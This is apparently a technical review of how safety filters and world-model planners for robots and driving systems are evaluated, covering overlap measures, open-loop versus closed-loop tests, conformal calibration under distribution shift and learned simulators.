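The best evidence in favour comes from Mootz and colleagues, who use recordings to measure how cautious an encoder forces a filter to be. A filter has to treat cases with the same latent state and action alike, but two recorded latent states are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers sort the recordings into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If cell j holds a_j safe cases and b_j unsafe ones,

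overlap = (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells)

This is also the smallest share of safe cases that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe case in the data. Such a filter has to refuse every cell with b_j ≥ 1, including all the safe cases in it, so it refuses at least the share in the formula. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches that share.

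Suppose the recordings fall into three cells.

| Cell | Safe cases | Unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

The filter must refuse B and C, which contain 50 of the 100 safe cases, so the overlap is 50%. If it were allowed to miss one unsafe case in ten, it could accept B and refuse only 20% of the safe cases. The result also depends on cell size. Splitting B into one cell with 25 safe cases and another with five safe cases and the unsafe case would lower the overlap to 25%. Overlap is therefore useful only for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells.

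Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block stands somewhere in the maze and appears only in the camera images. Each action is a series of five pushes, and if the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. In the first design, the filter uses the world model's latent state. The second does the same but also trains the world model on the safety labels. The third leaves the world model unchanged and gives the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

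The researchers calibrated every filter to miss about 2% of unsafe actions so that their false alarms could be compared. The same approach revealed the difference between the two rice-pouring filters, which spilled equally often. For reference, the table includes a filter that receives the simulator's full state.

| | World model's latent state | Latent state trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder | Full state |
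|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On recordings* | | | | |
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 | – |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% | – |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| *In control* | | | | |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% | 74% |
| Episodes ending at a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Episodes ending at the block | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The separate encoder has by far the lowest overlap, and its filter rejects about half as many safe actions as the other two designs. In closed-loop control, the planner reaches as many goals with this filter as with none, but without a filter 37% of episodes end at a wall and 11% at the block.

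The filters rank differently on harm. With the separate encoder, nine of 150 episodes ended at a wall, compared with one or two for the first design and none for the second. This may be partly because the ball moved more with the separate encoder and so had more chances to hit a wall. The other two filters left the ball short of the goal without a contact in 61% and 68% of episodes with a reachable goal, compared with 22% for the separate encoder. Low overlap predicted a more useful filter here, but it did not predict fewer contacts of every kind.

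Small differences on the recordings were a poor guide to closed-loop performance. The second design had slightly lower overlap than the first, but it refused slightly more safe actions and reached fewer goals. The full-state filter refused only about four percentage points fewer safe actions than the first design but reached nearly twice as many goals. A likely reason is that the recordings consist of random actions. Refusing a safe action has no effect on the episode if the planner would never propose it, but can end the episode if it is the only action that leads around a corner.

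A more targeted test shows that the first two encoders lack information about where the block stands. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state could not distinguish the scenes in any pair, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had discarded that information.

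The study covers one maze and one world model. In the closed-loop test, the separate encoder's filter also used a different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions on the recordings instead of 16%. The 19% rate is still well below the other two designs' rates.

### A planner that collapses while its model improves

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, looked for an offline warning sign of closed-loop failure and did not find one. They studied planning, not safety filtering, but latent safety filters depend on the same kind of world model. In LunarLander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land softly, a planner tried out 25-step action sequences in the world model and carried out the first action of the best one. In several training runs the planner's score rose, peaked and then collapsed, even though the world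 model's error on held-out recordings kept falling.

The researchers computed 27 offline measures and summarised each in four ways, such as its final value or its trend during training. They then tested whether any of the 108 resulting candidates predicted the collapse across 17 training runs. The best had a rank correlation of 0.82, but the best of 108 candidates can have a high correlation by chance. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the outcomes among the runs many times and recording the highest of the 108 correlations each time. The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.755 to 0.882, and no candidate exceeded its own threshold. On 12 new runs, the best candidate's correlations were −0.17 and −0.09.

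With only 17 runs, this test can detect only very strong predictors, so it may have missed a moderately useful one. Two other findings are harder to attribute to the small sample. The same data, settings and random seed led to collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. The error on which the best candidate predictor is based kept improving in 10 of the 12 new runs, including runs that collapsed.

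The paper's first version reported that an offline score tracked the planner's performance, with a correlation of −0.71 in a single training run. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

One weakness they found would also matter for a safety filter. A crash loses 100 points, and the model predicted a loss of about 80 when it received the observation of the crash. When it simulated the crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. The model underestimated the loss in this way in every run, so this doesn't explain why only some runs collapsed, but plans that led to a distant crash received only a small penalty.

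Work on planning suggests that offline scores can mislead because they may measure the wrong step. A planner often optimises a sequence of H actions, carries out only the first K, and then plans again. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) reports that scoring the predicted state at step H can make a usable model look bad, because the robot never carries out the plan that far. Scoring at step K repaired performance on two standard tasks, PushT and a navigation task called TwoRoom. It was not enough on a harder navigation task with a deceptive route, where the best planner of this kind succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 79 to 93% for a version that steered through intermediate waypoints.

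The other reason is that the scores may come from the wrong states. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found no correlation between prediction error and control success on PushT and TwoRoom. It measured the error on expert recordings, but the planner uses the model on states that its own candidate actions would reach. More varied actions do not necessarily solve this problem. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), varying the blocks of actions improved an offline score on three tasks, but the intervals for all eight closed-loop effects included zero.

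### What driving researchers changed

Researchers working on self-driving cars met the same problem years earlier. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and compared their errors on an expert's recordings with how often they reached a destination in simulation. Among the better networks, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial, usually in a turn, while the other completed most of its trips. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers also scored the networks on images from cameras facing left and right. Those images resemble what a car's camera records after the car has drifted off course.

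*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) later found that rankings could even reverse between open-loop and closed-loop tests. A simple rule-based planner scored 38 out of 100 open-loop and 77 closed-loop, while a learned planner scored 86 and 54. The open-loop score measured how closely a plan matched the human driver's path over eight seconds. Changing only the part of another planner's plan beyond the first two seconds doubled its open-loop score from 42 to 84. Its closed-loop score stayed at 92 because the car's controller used only the first two seconds. As in Vesessook and Yang's study, the open-loop score depended on steps that the vehicle never carried out.

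Newer benchmarks score a plan by its consequences rather than by how closely it resembles a human's. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates one plan made from recorded images for four seconds and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress. Its scores agreed with closed-loop results better than the older resemblance score did. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, still classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop because the planner gets no feedback and the traffic does not react.

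The second version tests what happens after a deviation. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, prepare images from positions around the human driver's path, up to two metres to each side. The planner first makes a plan from the real image, and the simulation carries it out for four seconds. It then makes a new plan from each prepared position. If s₁ is the score of the first plan and s₂ᵢ the score from position i,

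total score = s₁ × (weighted average of the s₂ᵢ), with weights wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between position i and the place where the first plan ended, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A failure therefore counts most if it starts where this planner would have taken the car. Across 83 planners, the correlation with closed-loop simulation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test. The planners received the true positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so the comparison supports the choice of positions but does not test whether the prepared images are realistic enough. A filter test could likewise start from states that an override would create, such as the tight turn around the obstacle in the first section.

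*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 simulated routes.

| Open-loop score | Planners | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path (lower is better) | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM total | 8 | 0.90 |
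| NAVSIM progress | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM collisions avoided | 8 | 0.45 |

The table does not show whether the collision score predicts collisions, because it compares that score with a closed-loop driving score that combines the distance completed with penalties for several kinds of mistake. The collision score looks like a poor predictor of the driving score, but the eight planners' collision scores were nearly identical, between 97.8 and 99.5, so there was little difference to rank them by.

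SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. Their data make that doubtful, because the scoring protocol they used reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive had a higher progress score than two of the planners that beat it. Whatever the cause, a cautious planner ranked too high despite a correlation of 0.90.

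Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo report in which closed-loop failures fell predictably with open-loop error among models of one family. That would make open-loop scores more useful for comparing versions of the same system. But some LunarLander runs collapsed while others using models of the same design did not, so developers would have to check whether the pattern holds for each system. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends reporting at least one test on real recordings and one in which other traffic reacts.

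### When a conformal guarantee stops applying

Conformal calibration does not remove the problem, because its limit on the miss rate holds only on average and only for cases that arise in the same way as the calibration cases. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, whereas the running filter checked actions proposed by a planner. On the recordings, the filter that used the world model's latent state missed 1.8% of all unsafe actions but 15.3% of those that were unsafe only because of the block. If a planner steered towards the block more often, so that half of its unsafe proposals were of this kind, the same filter would miss more than 7% of unsafe proposals overall.

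Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much less reliable an error limit can become when the test data differ from the calibration data. They used a world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm, and calibrated an error limit that should cover 90% of new predictions. The model made larger errors on larger movements. They then drew calibration cases mostly from the small movements and test cases mostly from the large ones. As they strengthened this shift, coverage fell from 90% to 82%, 69% and finally 55%.

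The remedy they tested is to give each calibration case a weight:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

The first ratio is how many times as often the robot now visits state s as before, and the second is how many times as often it chooses action a there. The error limit becomes the level below which 90% of the total weight lies, where the total includes some weight reserved for the new case. Setting the limit this way brought coverage back to 91%, even when the researchers estimated the weights from data.

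Their experiment was a favourable case because they designed the shift themselves, and calibration and test cases came from the same 192 movements. An override can take a robot to a state that is missing from the recordings, where d_old is zero and no weight can correct for the shift. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, and under the strongest shift 500 calibration cases counted as only about 73.

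Covering more prediction errors may not make a robot safer either. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested filters that keep a simulated car at a safe distance from the one in front. Two of the filters adjusted their margins while driving and covered about 84% of prediction errors, below the 90% target. Adding a minimum margin calculated from recordings raised coverage above 90% but did not increase the number of safe runs. This may be because at most steps the car is too far from danger for covering another error to matter.

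### Recalibrating on the filter's own runs

Calibrating on runs in which the filter is already active is circular, because the new threshold changes when the filter intervenes, which changes the states the robot reaches. Zhou and colleagues note that using a value calibrated on whole episodes to change a filter calls for fresh calibration or a separate limit on the resulting shift.

In the study with five filters for an overtaking task, Tabbara and colleagues handled this in two stages. They first set the threshold using runs of the uncalibrated filter, and acknowledged that runs of the calibrated filter might reach different states. They then fixed the filter, ran it from new random starts, and recorded the lowest margin in each run. With 99 such runs, the conformal rule from the first section gives at most a 5% chance that the next run's lowest margin falls below the fifth-lowest recorded.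 If the fifth-lowest is well above zero, the designer has good evidence that failures will be rare.

This second stage solves the problem because it is a closed-loop test. The result applies to that filter with that nominal policy and those kinds of starting conditions. If the designer changes the threshold after a disappointing result, the 99 runs do not apply to the new filter.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, try to carry a guarantee across such changes. Their example is a car near a pedestrian, who may cross in front of a slow car but not in front of one that speeds up. The researchers run the current plan several times and use conformal calibration to find a radius q around the pedestrian's predicted path. Before changing the plan, they enlarge the radius:

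new radius ≥ q + β × (largest change in the car's controls)

β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the controls. If q is 1.2 m, β is 0.5 and the controls change by at most 0.4, the car must use a radius of at least 1.4 m. The next set of runs then gives a new q. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance for controllers based on barrier functions.

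The method needs a trustworthy value of β, which may be available for a car moving smoothly. But a robot hand that pushes one millimetre further can knock a block off a table, so any valid β for that task could be too large to be useful. Repeated recalibration might also converge on its own. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies which guarantees hold once a predictor fits the data that its own use produces, and how much more calibration data they require.

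### Testing inside learned simulators

A learned simulator would avoid both the wrong states and most of the cost. It is a world model that generates the camera images a policy would receive after each action, so the policy can run in closed loop without a robot. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies this way from the starting images of real trials, and their ranking closely matched a leaderboard based on real robots. The whole test took 100 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

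World models have predicted the ranking of policies better than their absolute scores. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real-robot results on four tasks, but the policies did slightly better in the simulator. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made the tasks too easy, although that comparison had only five real runs per policy and task. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause is that earlier world models tended to show a completed task after the gripper had missed the object. Extra training in that study reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against an ordinary simulator.

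World models can also underrate policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from the same 300 starts in its own world model and in LIBERO, an ordinary simulator. Its model ranked all eight in the same order as LIBERO, with an average error of 2.8 points. A second world model underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, which would mislead anyone trying to choose the best one.

Some of these results come from open-loop tests. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted success rates of six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with their real success rates. But the world model received each policy's action sequence and the first image, so the policy never had to respond to the model's errors. DreamTrue's test also used fixed action sequences. This method cannot test a safety filter, because the filter has to change the actions.

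Learned simulators have so far been more convincing for finding safety hazards than for counting them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) edited images to add dangers and used a video model to predict what a policy would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. The study then rebuilt the scenes with real props and found the predicted unsafe behaviours there too. This confirms that the hazards were real, but it does not show how many others the video model would miss.

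The success-rate comparisons do not show that a learned simulator can measure a filter's violation rate. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. A safety filter can do both, since its overrides lead to unfamiliar states and its fallback policy may have learned to exploit a world model's mistakes. Testing a filter in the world model it was trained in would be especially misleading. For example, the simulated car that jumped past a forbidden area in its world model's predictions would pass every such test.

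The differences between good filters are also small. In the paired *WAtcher* trials, the hazard rates with Safe-Guard and the rival monitor differed by only 4.5 percentage points, which is less than DreamTrue's average error. Errors that affect both filters equally would cancel out in a comparison, but a simulator that shows failed grasps as successes may also hide slips and drops, and with them the better filter's advantage in preventing them.
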